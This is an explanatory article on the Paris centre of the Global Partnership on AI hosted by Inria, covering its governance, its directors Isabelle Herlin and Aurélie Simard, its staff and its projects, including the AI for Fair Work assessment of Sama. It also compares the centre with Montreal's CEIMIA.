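# Directors of GPAI's Paris Centre of Expertise at Inria

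## What the Paris centre is and what its director can decide

The Paris centre is one of three national offices that support the experts of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, hosts the centre. Its two documented directors are Isabelle Herlin and, later, Aurélie Simard. Herlin was director from 2020, according to *Isabelle Herlin*, a biography from the Canadian research charity CIFAR. *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI*, a page from the Montreal counterpart, CEIMIA, lists Simard as executive director.

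A group of governments wanted outside experts to work on AI together, and the Paris Centre of Expertise exists to run that work. It does no laboratory research of its own and is separate from the similarly named Inria Paris Centre, which houses scientific research teams.

### How GPAI came about

GPAI began as a Franco-Canadian idea. On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit, ministers of the two countries called for an international study group on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described a group that would bring together government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society, work independently, and rely on "a small permanent structure". That December, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and France's digital affairs secretary announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, according to the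 Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports at its members' request and set up working groups. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, director of Inria's AI Programme, compared the ambition to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

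The panel had become a "partnership" by August 2019, when G7 leaders took note of the proposal at Biarritz. In October, President Emmanuel Macron told a forum in Paris that a secretariat at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and two centres of expertise would support it. One centre would be in Montreal and the other in Paris, under Inria. These dates come from FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a repost of the French launch release. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI on 15 June 2020, about eight months after France had picked Inria as host.

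The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out four themes for the working groups. Montreal took responsible AI and data governance. Paris took the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, according to GPAI's first website.

### Who does what

The member governments make the decisions through the Council, which meets once a year at ministerial level and three times a year at working level, as the Executive Council. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the Executive Council approves each year's work plan, appoints the experts and assigns every working group to a centre. It may also give the centres "substantive guidance and direction". The Secretariat at the OECD serves the Council and the Steering Committee, a smaller body of governments and experts that prepares the work plan. In 2022 the members expressly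 excluded the Secretariat from the technical and substantive side of the experts' work.

The experts do the research. They serve as individuals and do not represent a country or an employer, and GPAI does not pay them. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives the expected commitment as about six to eight hours a month. Each working group elects its own co-chairs for one-year terms, proposes projects, and picks at least three of its members to lead each project. All of a project's leads must approve its report before the group can publish it, and only the group's experts are responsible for the content.

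The experts volunteer six to eight hours a month, so the centres handle work such as hiring contractors and keeping accounts. In 2020 the founders promised "administrative and research support"; by 2022 the wording in the Terms was "operational and administrative assistance", which is slightly narrower. In practice a centre plans the groups' meetings and helps the experts carry out their projects. It takes in money for those projects, signs contracts with service providers and outside specialists, and reports on the budget. The centres also run the election of the experts' chair and administer the competition for people who nominate themselves as experts, though the Steering Committee makes the selection and the Council confirms it.

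In its recruitment notice *Cheffe / Chef de projet du Centre d'expertise de Paris*, Inria described the Paris centre as giving experts resources for their projects, from design through to dissemination. Le Voyer said of the centres in his interview with Inria that "they organize, promote, and federate".

None of this amounts to setting policy. The Council issues GPAI's public statements and recommendations, and the country in the chair speaks for the members. Any view a director gave on how states should regulate AI would be personal or Inria's.

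Under the 2022 rules, the centre also had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee before collaborating on a project when the collaboration involved significant funds or other support. An objection from a single member, including one government, was enough to stop it. The director could run a project but could not choose it or sign off its findings.

### Four names for one office

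The centre's name has changed several times, and the names overlap. The original name, "Centre of Expertise", goes back to the October 2019 announcement and the June 2020 founding statement, and GPAI was still using it in November 2021.

The term "Expert Support Centre" predates the 2024 merger with the OECD's AI work, although the merger document uses it throughout. The members adopted it in the Terms of Reference they approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022.

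The current official name is "Centre of the GPAI Expert Community". The OECD uses it in *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, alongside highlights of the 2026 work plan. NICT, which hosts the Tokyo centre, uses it in *What is GPAI?*, where the membership list is dated April 2026. These dates show that the name is in use, but not when the members or the OECD introduced it.

Inria calls the Paris centre the "Centre of Expertise for International Cooperation on AI". The recruitment notice, for a job starting on 1 April 2025, uses a French version of this name in its title, but its text still links the "Centre d'expertise de Paris" to GPAI. *Aurélie Simard*, a profile published by the software source code archive Software Heritage, gives Simard a title based on Inria's name for the centre. CEIMIA calls the three offices together the "Network of Centres for International Cooperation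 on AI", but on the same page it captions a photograph of their heads with variants of "Expert Support Centre". Anyone searching for the Paris director needs to try all of these names.

### What the 2024 agreement changed

The OECD housed the Secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and the members extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024 to give themselves time. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's own AI work and keep the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the merger.

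The terms are in a concept note of 26 June 2024 (GPAI 2024, document GPAI(2024)5/REV2), which set out an "integrated partnership" of all GPAI and OECD countries. The Executive Council approved the note that day and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as consent. It had accepted an earlier draft on 4 June on the condition that the text say more about the role of the centres, so the governments were evidently still discussing the centres' standing. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* still refers readers to the note for the full details of how GPAI works.

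In 2024 the Paris director gained a regular hearing, but no part in the member countries' decisions. The old Steering Committee had six places for governments, six for experts and none for the centres. Each centre now has a seat on a new Steering Group, which meets perhaps once a month to prepare business for the Plenary, the members' main working body. Each centre may put projects on the Steering Group's agenda, but the note calls the group "non-decisional". In the Plenary, the centres are observers who can join the discussion, and the member countries decide by consensus.

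The centres existed to support the working groups, but they have lost a good part of that work to the OECD. The Secretariat, which the 2022 Terms had kept out of substantive work, now coordinates the merged community of experts and drafts the partnership's reports in consultation with them. The centres keep the practical work of applied projects and innovation workshops, along with a planned "Lab" for experiments, an "Incubator" for scaling projects up and an "Academy" for training.

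France still pays for the Paris centre directly, as Canada and Japan do for theirs, and individual projects may receive other support. The members can deny a Paris project the GPAI name, but the French state controls the centre's core funding.

### One project, two routes

Suppose the director wants to produce a guide for hospitals on consulting nurses before installing an AI tool that draws up staff rosters. There are two ways to do this, and the steps described here come from the concept note.

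The first is to get the guide into the official programme of work:

1. The centre proposes it in the Steering Group, which may help turn it into a proposal for the Plenary.
2. The Plenary, which meets at least twice a year and can also decide in writing between sessions, adopts it into the programme by consensus.
3. The Secretariat writes an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comments.
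4. The Secretariat develops the full text, again consulting the experts.
5. The Plenary approves and declassifies the guide, and the OECD publishes it on the GPAI webpage with both logos.

The director can speak at several of these points but cannot decide the outcome alone at any of them. Since the Plenary works by consensus, one determined government can delay the guide at the beginning or the end. A practical project that the centre leads, such as a trial in three hospitals, need not follow the Secretariat's drafting steps, but the Plenary must still review and approve its results before they can carry the GPAI brand.

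The second route runs outside the programme of work. The centre and its experts send their proposal through the Secretariat to the members, who have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of an affiliated label. The centre then goes ahead with outside funding, because the partnership's budget does not cover such projects. The guide carries a separate visual identity so that readers can distinguish it from work the governments have approved. The OECD now calls these GPAI Associated Projects and counts nine of them in the 2026 work plan.

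GPAI left open how much freedom this gives the director. Members may comment, but the annex describing the procedure has no rule for what happens if one of them objects. Under the 2022 Terms, a single objection was enough to stop a sponsored collaboration. On a plain reading, the affiliated route carries no such veto, so it gives the director the most freedom. The centre would still be unwise to ignore a hostile comment, because it needs the same governments' goodwill in the Steering Group.

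### The centre inside Inria

The director's position is governed partly by GPAI's rules and partly by French administration. The centre belongs to Inria's AI Programme, which also coordinates national work on AI research, technology transfer and support for public policy. The AI Programme is part of the Programme Agency for digital science and technology, which the French state entrusted to Inria in January 2024, a month after a presidential speech on research. The Agency's executive director, Sophie Proust, is part of Inria's general management, according to Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025). *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (Proust, 2025) listed Le Voyer as head of the AI Programme, one of nine programmes tied to national strategies.

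The centre is more than three years older than the Agency, so this chain cannot apply to its first years. Even then, the centre was linked to the national AI effort, since Herlin coordinated the French AI research programme while directing the centre. Le Voyer told Inria that the institute's role in GPAI also supports France's digital diplomacy.

The section on the centres in GPAI's Terms lists the offices' duties but does not mention a director. The nearest thing to a job description for the director is Inria's notice for a project manager to work under the head of the centre. The head has real choices about where the centre puts its effort. The project manager would look for possible initiatives, study with the head whether each was worthwhile and feasible, and set up the ones they kept. The head also initiates the centre's events and contributes to the quality of project results and to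 how the centre promotes them.

Other parts of Inria help carry them out. Contracts involve the institute's legal affairs department, and the AI Programme's administrative and financial coordinator helps track project spending. Communications also run through the Programme. Inria does not specify in the notice who signs contracts or above what sum the director needs someone else's approval.

It also does not identify the director's superior. Le Voyer is the most likely candidate, because his programme runs the centre, with Proust above him at the Agency. This is an inference from the centre's place in the organisation, as the formal reporting line is undocumented.

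## Who has led and staffed the centre

### Isabelle Herlin, from 2020

Isabelle Herlin, the earliest documented director, was a scientist who had moved into research management. According to CIFAR, she has a doctorate in computer science and a habilitation in mathematics (the French qualification for supervising doctoral students), both from University Paris 6. She began as a research professor there and then joined Inria, where she has been a "research director" since 1996. In France this title is a senior scientific grade, unrelated to running the GPAI centre.

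At Inria she created and led two research teams, in image processing and data assimilation (correcting a numerical model with real measurements, as weather forecasters do). Neither field is close to employment or the commercial use of AI, the subjects of the centre's two working groups. Her management experience was more relevant to the job. She directed Inria's research centre in Lille from 2017 to 2019, then represented Inria at the European Commission from mid-2019 to mid-2020.

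That last post ended around the time GPAI launched in June 2020, so Herlin probably took over the Paris centre at the launch or within a few months of it. CIFAR gives only the year. Inria had known since October 2019 that it would host the centre, and it is unclear who prepared the office in the meantime.

Herlin's other job, coordinating the French AI research programme, was a large undertaking. In March 2018 President Macron had announced a national AI plan with €1.5 billion over five years, of which 45%, or about €675 million, was for research and higher education. *Bulletin No 113* (2021) of AfIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, gives these figures. The research programme included four new AI institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and 41 research chairs elsewhere. There is no record of how Herlin divided her time, but she can hardly have handled the daily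 business of two international working groups alone.

CIFAR also credits her with creating LaborIA (which it spells "LaborAI"), a joint laboratory with the French labour ministry on AI at work. CIFAR, a Canadian charity, has a biography of her because she sits on an international scientific advisory committee for Canada's national AI strategy.

### Aurélie Simard

Much less is public about Aurélie Simard. CEIMIA and Software Heritage both list her as executive director, but neither gives her education, her earlier posts or the date she started. The OECD also has a profile of her, which is easy to miss because its heading, *Aurélie Aurélie*, repeats her first name in place of her surname.

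The Software Heritage profile describes Simard's job most fully. She leads a team that builds "multi-stakeholder ecosystems", or networks of researchers, companies and civil society groups from different countries. The networks work on problems in developing AI and bringing it into the economy, aiming for its use to be responsible, fair and in the public interest. Simard and her team then try to bring the results to the attention of decision-making bodies in international organisations.

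The shorter OECD profile makes a bigger claim, that she is "shaping global AI policy". This is generous, because the office she heads has no part in the members' decisions.

These few sentences come closest to stating Simard's views on international cooperation. The OECD lists her as a contributor to its blog, the AI Wonk, but her profile there has no articles, and no signed article or recorded talk setting out her own position has been found.

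Her profiles mention no second post like Herlin's, so Inria may have made the headship a full-time job, although short biographies often leave things out. The title has also changed from "director" to "executive director", the title CEIMIA uses for its own head. There is no sign that the post's powers also changed.

### When the post changed hands

Neither Inria nor GPAI appears to have published a dated announcement of the handover, so the date has to be inferred.

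CIFAR's biography names Herlin as director and says Herlin had created the LaborIA laboratory. On 19 November 2021 the labour minister, Élisabeth Borne, signed the agreement with Inria to set up LaborIA, according to the French Ministry of Labour's *Signature d'une convention entre Inria et le ministère du Travail* (2021). CIFAR therefore probably wrote the biography around then or later. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that Herlin was still director at that time, since organisations sometimes add an achievement to an old biography without updating the job title.

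CIFAR's biography describes Herlin as coordinating the French AI research programme "since 2020", but that wording is not evidence that she still holds the post. OECD's *Bertrand Braunschweig*, an undated profile, similarly describes him as coordinating the research part of France's AI plan "since December 2018". Read literally, the two biographies place both of them in what looks like the same job. More likely, Herlin succeeded Braunschweig and nobody updated his profile.

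Simard's earliest dated appearance is in the acknowledgements of *Generative AI and the future of work global dialogue* (Monaco and Nurski, 2024). GPAI thanks Marie-Fleur Simmet, Edouard Havis and Simard, all at Inria, in that order and without job titles. The report's cover is dated December 2024, but its suggested citation is dated January 2025. Simard might already have been head of the centre, or she might have been working on the project in another role.

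In its notice for a project manager to start on 1 April 2025, Inria calls the head of the centre "la Responsable", in the feminine, so a woman evidently held the post when Inria wrote the notice. She could have been either Herlin or Simard.

CEIMIA's page gives Simard's title and describes GPAI as already part of the integrated partnership with the OECD, so CEIMIA must have written or revised the page in mid-2024 or later.

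The handover therefore probably came after November 2021, but the documents give no firm latest date. December 2024 would be the latest date only if GPAI was thanking Simard as head of the centre, and the acknowledgements don't make clear whether it was.

A third director, perhaps an interim one, could have served in the three years between the two dated clues, but none appears in the available documents. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2021) names nobody from the centre. In the foreword to the 2022 report, the co-chairs thank the group's experts and project leaders but no centre staff.

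### The named staff

The earliest staff member on record is Sarah Lamoudi. GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (November 2020) credits her in its list of contributors with supporting the group as "Project leader, The Paris Centre of Expertise, Inria". The list does not include Herlin.

Lamoudi was also the public contact for the Future of Work group, which had 27 experts in 15 countries in late 2020. In *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work*, a blog post from before the experts' first plenary in December 2020, Harayama and Bauer asked readers to send her examples of AI in workplaces and gave her address for questions about the group. The centre was also the contact point for the innovation and commercialisation group, but the post does not make clear whether Lamoudi handled both.

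The OECD's later archive page, *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*, which covers the years to 2024, lists the Paris Centre of Expertise as the contact instead of a named person.

Simmet and Havis appear next, in the acknowledgements of December 2024. GPAI thanks them for their support but does not describe their duties, so it is unclear whether either was a project manager.

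The roles are clearer for two more recent members of staff:

- Anaya Kumar was project lead of the AI@work Labs Network at Inria in January 2026. The network connects research laboratories that study how AI affects work. Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, wrote its annual report, which includes a review of existing research and a survey of the five founding laboratories.
- Jean Constantin is a project manager at the centre, according to OECD's *Jean Constantin*. His project, VIADUCT, studies the difficulties of obtaining data to train AI and looks for technical, economic and governance solutions. The profile is undated, but the project is current: OECD's *Inria Centre of the GPAI Expert Community* lists a VIADUCT paper from 12 February 2026.

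With Herlin and Simard, this makes seven names in about six years. The list is certainly incomplete, because the names come from acknowledgements, contact details and online profiles. The size of the team is unknown.

Some people who worked on the centre's projects were not on its staff. In 2021 GPAI funded a postdoctoral researcher, employed by Oxford University, for the Future of Work group's project on fair work. That year five students, called "GPAI Junior investigators", conducted interviews for the group under the experts' supervision. Being named in a GPAI report is therefore weak evidence that someone worked at the centre. An Inria affiliation makes the evidence stronger but not conclusive, since Inria has other people working on AI and employment.

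### What a project manager does

Inria's notice for the 2025 post is the best description of the work done by staff below the director. The person hired would take on one or more of three assignments.

The first was to build up and run a network of experts from government, science, industry and civil society who study how AI is changing work. The second was to create and run an international network of students to study responsible AI. The third was to assess and manage experiments in designing AI tools that would be good for the economy, society and the environment.

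In each case the project manager would organise the partners' joint work and follow a project from identifying what was needed to presenting the results.

Inria would accept candidates with a background in either data science and engineering or the humanities and social sciences. It asked for experience managing innovation projects in a scientific or international setting, good French and English, and a sense of diplomacy. Diplomacy was a reasonable requirement because the office's partners include governments and researchers in many countries.

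The assignments fit the centre's later projects fairly well. Kumar's network resembles the first assignment, although its members are laboratories rather than individual experts. The second matches the AI Grand Challenge, which the OECD lists as Inria's part of a student project shared by the three centres. Constantin's work on data sharing is closest to the third, though the fit is looser. These similarities don't show who got the job in 2025, and Inria's notice does not name the head the new recruit would work under.

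### People easily mistaken for the directors

**Fabien Le Voyer** heads Inria's AI Programme, which includes the centre. He can be mistaken for the centre's director because he has spoken publicly about its work, including in a 2025 interview with Inria.

**Isabelle Ryl** is probably the easiest to confuse with Herlin. Both are computer scientists named Isabelle who have headed Inria research centres, and Ryl has a doctorate from Lille, where Herlin directed the Inria centre. Ryl once ran Inria's Paris research centre, not GPAI's office there. In October 2018, before GPAI existed, she became director of PRAIRIE, according to RAISE Summit's *Isabelle Ryl*. PRAIRIE, in Paris, is one of the four institutes in the national research programme that Herlin later coordinated. Ryl is now AI adviser to the president of Université PSL, according to the university's *Isabelle Ryl*.

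**Bertrand Braunschweig** coordinated the research part of the national AI plan, apparently before Herlin took over. He had also directed Inria's research centres in Rennes and then Saclay. His OECD profile has a GPAI label, but its biography doesn't mention a post at the Paris centre. Herlin both coordinated the national research and directed the GPAI office, but these were separate jobs.

**Yann Ferguson** directs LaborIA, the laboratory that Herlin created with the labour ministry. He had that title by 5 February 2025, when he spoke at a Paris meeting listed in the Franco-British Council's *AI from the top, AI from the ground* (2025). In 2020 he was a sociologist at an engineering school in Toulouse and led the collection of workplace examples for GPAI's Future of Work group. The OECD's archive page later lists him as an external expert from Inria, but no document names him as head of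 the centre.

**The working-group co-chairs** led the experts, while the director ran the office that supported them. Wilhelm Bauer and Yuko Harayama co-chaired the Future of Work group in 2020, and Matthias Peissner joined them in 2021. Peissner and Uday Desai were co-chairs in 2022, and Lucía Velasco and Alexandre Shee held the role in December 2024. All of them appear prominently in reports that Inria staff helped to produce. Harayama later headed GPAI's Tokyo centre.

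## What the centre did for its two working groups and since

Experts in the two working groups wrote most of the reports that the Paris centre supported. The centre's staff organised the projects and, in at least one case, hired some of the authors.

### The Future of Work group

This group studied how AI affects workers and workplaces, and how employers and workers could prepare for it. Its mandate included job quality, inclusion, and health and safety.

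GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report November 2021* (2021) lists 34 experts and an OECD observer in the group. Of the experts, 25 came from science, seven from industry, one from a government and one from a trade union. One trade unionist is very few for a group about work. The balance had improved by November 2022, when four of the group's experts, all from unions, were advising on one project. The OECD archive lists 25 experts, including the two co-chairs for 2024.

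| Year | Experts | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27 | Wilhelm Bauer, Yuko Harayama |
| 2021 | 34 | Bauer, Harayama, Matthias Peissner |
| 2022 | not found | Uday Desai, Peissner |
| 2023 | not found | Peissner, Lucía Velasco |
| 2024 | 25 | Alexandre Shee, Velasco |

For its first project, the group collected real cases of AI at work. The experts wrote a questionnaire about why an organisation had adopted a system, whether workers or their representatives had helped design it, how people interacted with it, and how it had affected jobs and working conditions. They gathered 53 cases in about five months. According to GPAI, some of the applications could improve employees' wellbeing, and success depended on people and AI working well together. The experts also thought industry needed to talk more with unions and employers' organisations about its use of AI.

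The group called these observations exploratory, which is about right, because it had found some of its cases through a public appeal and companies are more likely to volunteer a success than a failure. The 53 cases show what some employers were doing in 2020, but not how common those practices were.

The collection continued as the AI Observatory at the Workplace in 2021 and the AI Observation Platform from 2022. In 2023 the experts added case studies from students in Japan and Mexico.

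By then the group had turned much of its attention to generative AI. In 2024 it held roundtables in Asia, Europe and Latin America on how people expected the technology to change their work. Monaco and Nurski's report on the roundtables records opinions and expectations, not measurements of jobs or pay.

### AI for Fair Work

GPAI launched its AI for Fair Work project in October 2021 to turn the general AI principles that the OECD had adopted in 2019 into standards for the workplace. A team at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford, did the initial research, and GPAI paid for all of it.

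The team began with published work on AI and employment, eventually reviewing 311 items. It drafted a set of principles, revised them with the working group and then took them to outsiders. It held 21 interviews of about an hour each and a focus group of four people. The team gave the most interviews, eight, to trade unions and other worker representatives because it thought earlier statements of AI ethics had favoured managers and owners. A survey in August and September 2022 drew 117 more responses, which the team used for its final edits.

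Cant, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *AI for Fair Work Report*, set out ten principles for employers:

1. Meet basic labour standards, whatever the technology.
2. Look after workers elsewhere in the supply chain, such as those who label training data.
3. Explain to workers how AI affects them.
4. Check systems for discrimination and remove it.
5. Let people challenge decisions about them.
6. Collect as little data as possible and give workers access to it.
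7. Protect workers from surveillance and an excessive pace of work.
8. Redesign jobs with the workers, to avoid job losses and deskilling.
9. Test systems before using them.
10. Negotiate over AI with workers collectively.

The most demanding part is a rule about "red lines". If a system can't meet the principles, an employer should not use it, however large the benefits. Many developers prefer to weigh risks against rewards, which would allow a very useful system to have some harmful effects. Cant and colleagues replied that people who make this argument tend to take most of the reward and little of the risk. They would let employers and workers bargain over the trade-offs, but only once a system had met the minimum.

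This report also has the best evidence of what the Paris centre did. Its credits list three of the five authors, Callum Cant, Funda Ustek Spilda and David Brand, as contracted by the centre, but the working group agreed to make the report public. The acknowledgements thank Isabelle Herlin and three colleagues at the centre: Laetitia Cuignet, Catherine Pacherie-Simeral and Edouard Havis. They place Herlin there as late as November 2022, a year after the LaborIA agreement, but don't give her title.

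### The test at Sama

In 2023 the Oxford team tested the principles on two employers, Amazon in the UK and Sama in East Africa. Sama was a data-annotation company whose staff labelled images and other data used to train AI systems. It hired people from poor backgrounds in Kenya and Uganda and had a reputation as an ethical employer.

Sama itself asked for the assessment. The researchers came from Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores companies on working conditions. They visited two of Sama's sites in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, and held 46 interviews with workers and managers. Sama helped the researchers contact some of the workers, but they found others without its knowledge, a sensible precaution when employees may fear for their jobs.

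For scoring, the researchers cut the ten principles to five: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. GPAI's *AI for Fair Work* (2025) explains that they chose these five because participants in the two workplace studies kept raising them. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can't earn the second without the first.

The first findings suggested that Sama met none of the five principles. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda et al., 2023) described unpaid overtime, pay that could be well below the company's own living-wage figures, and a "culture of fear" among staff. Many workers were on one- or three-month contracts, some of them for years. One annotator in Gulu said her daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800 and that she had worked seven days a week for over a year.

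The team gave Sama these findings in August 2023, and the company agreed to 24 changes. The main ones on pay and contracts were:

- **Base pay.** From 1 September 2023 Sama would pay everyone at least a living wage, calculated by the Anker method, a standard way of estimating what a worker and their dependants need for a decent life. About 4,000 workers stood to gain up to 15%.
- **Overtime.** Sama would monitor working hours, offer time off in return for extra hours and discipline managers who broke the rules.
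- **Contracts.** The default contract would go from one month to 12 months or, on some projects, last until the client's own contract ended. Sama could make an exception if it had good reason to think a project would finish early.

Sama's final score was five out of ten, with two points for pay, two for conditions and one for contracts. Several of these points were for promises the company had only just made.

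GPAI funded the study, and Cant and colleagues thanked CEIMIA and Havis, the "Project Leader (Inria)". Sama paid nothing and had no veto over the findings. Its main contact for the study, Alex Shee, was a GPAI expert and is probably the Alexandre Shee who co-chaired the Future of Work group in 2024. That connection is closer than ideal, but the harsh first findings suggest it did not soften the research.

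### How long the changes lasted

Fairwork went back two years later, this time with money from the German development ministry. Fairwork (2025) gave Sama three out of ten and could not confirm that the company had kept seven of its 24 promises. Contracts now lasted as long as the projects people worked on, but Sama had not made one-year contracts the default and still offered no permanent jobs.

Sama also lost its living-wage point. It had calculated the wage without including food for dependants, although food is usually a poor household's largest expense. Its minimum pay in Kenya was 30,805 shillings a month (about $238), below independent estimates of a living wage for a family.

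The fall from five to three does not mean that conditions got worse. In 2025 Fairwork gave no points for promises Sama had not yet carried out. The evidence also differed, because Sama did not let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff. They instead interviewed 32 workers reached through unions, other contacts and social media. Workers recruited this way may well have more complaints than their colleagues. Some improvements had lasted, such as the end of invasive screen monitoring, and Sama made or promised 22 more changes during the second assessment.

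In April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 staff in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce. Vota (2026) argued in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that the development organisations behind Sama's model had ignored its dependence on one client. Citing a letter to creditors, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that by November the company was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits.

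Sama is still the clearest case of the Paris centre's work changing something outside GPAI. Thousands of people were due a pay rise because of a project the centre helped to run. But Sama had volunteered, so it was probably more willing to change than most employers, and better contracts could not protect its staff when a big client left.

The principles have outlasted the company and GPAI's funding. Fairwork has also applied them to two other annotation firms, Appen and Humans in the Loop. It now runs a certification scheme for the companies that buy this kind of work. Pressuring buyers is more useful than pressuring annotation firms if a client can end a thousand jobs by leaving.

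### The innovation and commercialisation group

The centre's other working group looked for ways to turn AI research into products, especially for small and medium-sized firms. It began with 30 experts from 15 countries. Its co-chairs were Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, of the French industry association Hub France IA, and Jean-François Gagné, founder of Element AI, according to GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2025), an online summary of the 2020 report. Laurence Liew of AI Singapore later replaced Gagné.

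GPAI (2023) counted 33 experts in the group, 18 of them from industry and ten from science. This balance suited a group focused on business, and was almost the reverse of the Future of Work group's two years earlier.

The experts built a website for small firms, the AI4SME Portal, where companies without AI specialists can find recommendations for adopting AI. A similar site for farming was still under construction in November 2023. Another goal of the farming project was to help growers produce more food on less land while respecting local practices.

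The intellectual-property work dealt with a problem that AI developers of any size face, since they need data that other people may own. The OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* lists four main results:

- A **primer**, from 2021 with another edition in 2022, introduces intellectual property to people who work on AI or make policy about it.
- A preliminary **report on licensing** (2022) is for people who want to share a dataset or a trained model on agreed terms.
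- **Guidelines on scraping** (2022) are for developers who collect publicly accessible data, for example from websites.
- A **report on contracts** (2023) makes the case for standard terms, so that two organisations sharing data don't have to start from nothing. The experts planned an "incubator" in 2024 to develop such terms.

A start-up that wanted to train a model on hotel reviews, for instance, could consult the scraping guidelines before collecting the reviews and the licensing report before letting another company use the model.

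It is hard to tell whether anyone used the portal or the group's work on contracts, because GPAI does not appear to have published visitor numbers or an example of a contract based on that work. The OECD notes that its members never approved these reports, so they are not evidence of what governments thought.

### LaborIA and the Paris summit

LaborIA opened in November 2021 and studies what AI does to jobs, skills and working conditions. Its researchers observe workplaces, interview people and run experiments with employers. They have looked at recruitment, logistics and the use of generative AI in art schools. LaborIA also makes tools, including a set of cards and a self-assessment for organisations considering adopting AI.

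Inria and the French labour ministry run LaborIA, which primarily serves French public policy and is not a GPAI project. It is linked to the Paris centre through Herlin, who created LaborIA, and through shared work. LaborIA contributed to GPAI's collection of workplace cases in 2023 and later became a founding member of the centre's network of laboratories.

GPAI held its annual summit in Paris in the same month that LaborIA opened. Inria's documented role was supporting the Future of Work group's summit report through the centre. It is unclear whether Inria also organised the event.

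### Projects since the 2024 agreement

The Paris centre now has projects under its own name, where it once mostly supported other people's. The most developed is the AI@Work Labs network, which has five founding members:

- LaborIA in France
- the Institute for the Future of Work in the UK
- Obvia, a research network in Quebec
- the AI Institute of Brazil's National Laboratory of Scientific Computing
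- the AI Social Impact Lab at NASK, a Polish research institute

The network belongs to a group of observatories, run by the OECD and the International Labour Organization, that began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The observatories mostly work with statistics, while the laboratories go into workplaces to study how staff, particularly non-managers, use AI.

In her January 2026 report for the centre, Kumar reviewed research published since 2021 and found that much of it studied individual workers at a single point in time. She found little on how their roles change over several years, or on how AI alters the balance of power in an organisation. She also surveyed the five laboratories and found that their interests overlapped on the quality of work, skills, and the governance of AI.

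That makes a good case for the network, but it is more a research plan than a result. The studies in the report are the laboratories' own, and the first joint projects are due in 2026, so it is too early to look for influence on policy.

The centre's student project, the AI Grand Challenge, grew out of a scheme that the Future of Work group started in 2021. Students in the three centres' shared programme also hold online discussions and write blogs, reports and policy briefs. There is no record of the number of students or what they have built.

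VIADUCT, the data-sharing project, takes up a problem that the innovation group had worked on. It brings organisations that hold data together with AI developers and looks for lawful arrangements that both sides can trust and that give the data holders a reason to take part. The OECD does not name a lead centre in its description of the 2026 work plan, but Inria very probably leads the project, since the project manager works at the Paris centre and the OECD lists VIADUCT's February 2026 paper among that centre's publications.

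In 2026, Inria published a policy paper on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. According to Inria (2026), a working group from its Programme Agency wrote the paper for discussions among the G7 countries, after five workshops with more than 80 participants. One of the paper's nine recommendations is to investigate the effects on workers, a subject the Paris centre knows well. The centre belongs to the same Agency, so its staff may have helped, but Inria does not mention the centre and there is no basis for crediting its director with the paper.

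## How the Paris centre differs from CEIMIA in Montreal

CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, supported two of GPAI's four working groups, and the Paris centre supported the other two. They differ mainly in legal status, as CEIMIA is a separate non-profit with its own board, while the Paris centre is an office inside Inria.

CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025) describes the centres in Canada, France and Japan as three independent entities with separate funding. The Paris centre belongs to Inria's Programme Agency, and such agencies have no legal personality, according to *Les agences de programmes* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the French national audit office. The independent entity in France can therefore only be Inria itself.

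| | Paris centre | CEIMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Unit of a public research institute | International non-profit |
| Founders | France, with Inria as host | Canada and Quebec, through Montréal International |
| Governing board | None of its own found | Eight directors in March 2025 |
| Funding | French state; amount not found | Up to C$15 million over the first five years, plus project money |
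| Head | Isabelle Herlin from 2020, later Aurélie Simard | Jacques Rajotte (interim) from July 2020, later Sophie Fallaha |
| Number of staff | Not found | Not found |
| Original working groups | Future of Work; Innovation and Commercialisation | Responsible AI; Data Governance |
| Present work | AI at work, data sharing, student projects | Mentoring for AI teams, government data, student projects |

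### How Canada and Quebec set up CEIMIA

In March 2018, before it had an organisation to fund, Quebec offered C$5 million to create or attract an international AI body in Montreal. The grant went to Montréal International, which the Canadian technology news site BetaKit describes as a public-private non-profit that promotes investment in the region.

On 6 September 2019 the Canadian and Quebec governments announced the Montreal centre, and Canada promised up to C$10 million over five years. The federal industry department, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, published the details in *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019).

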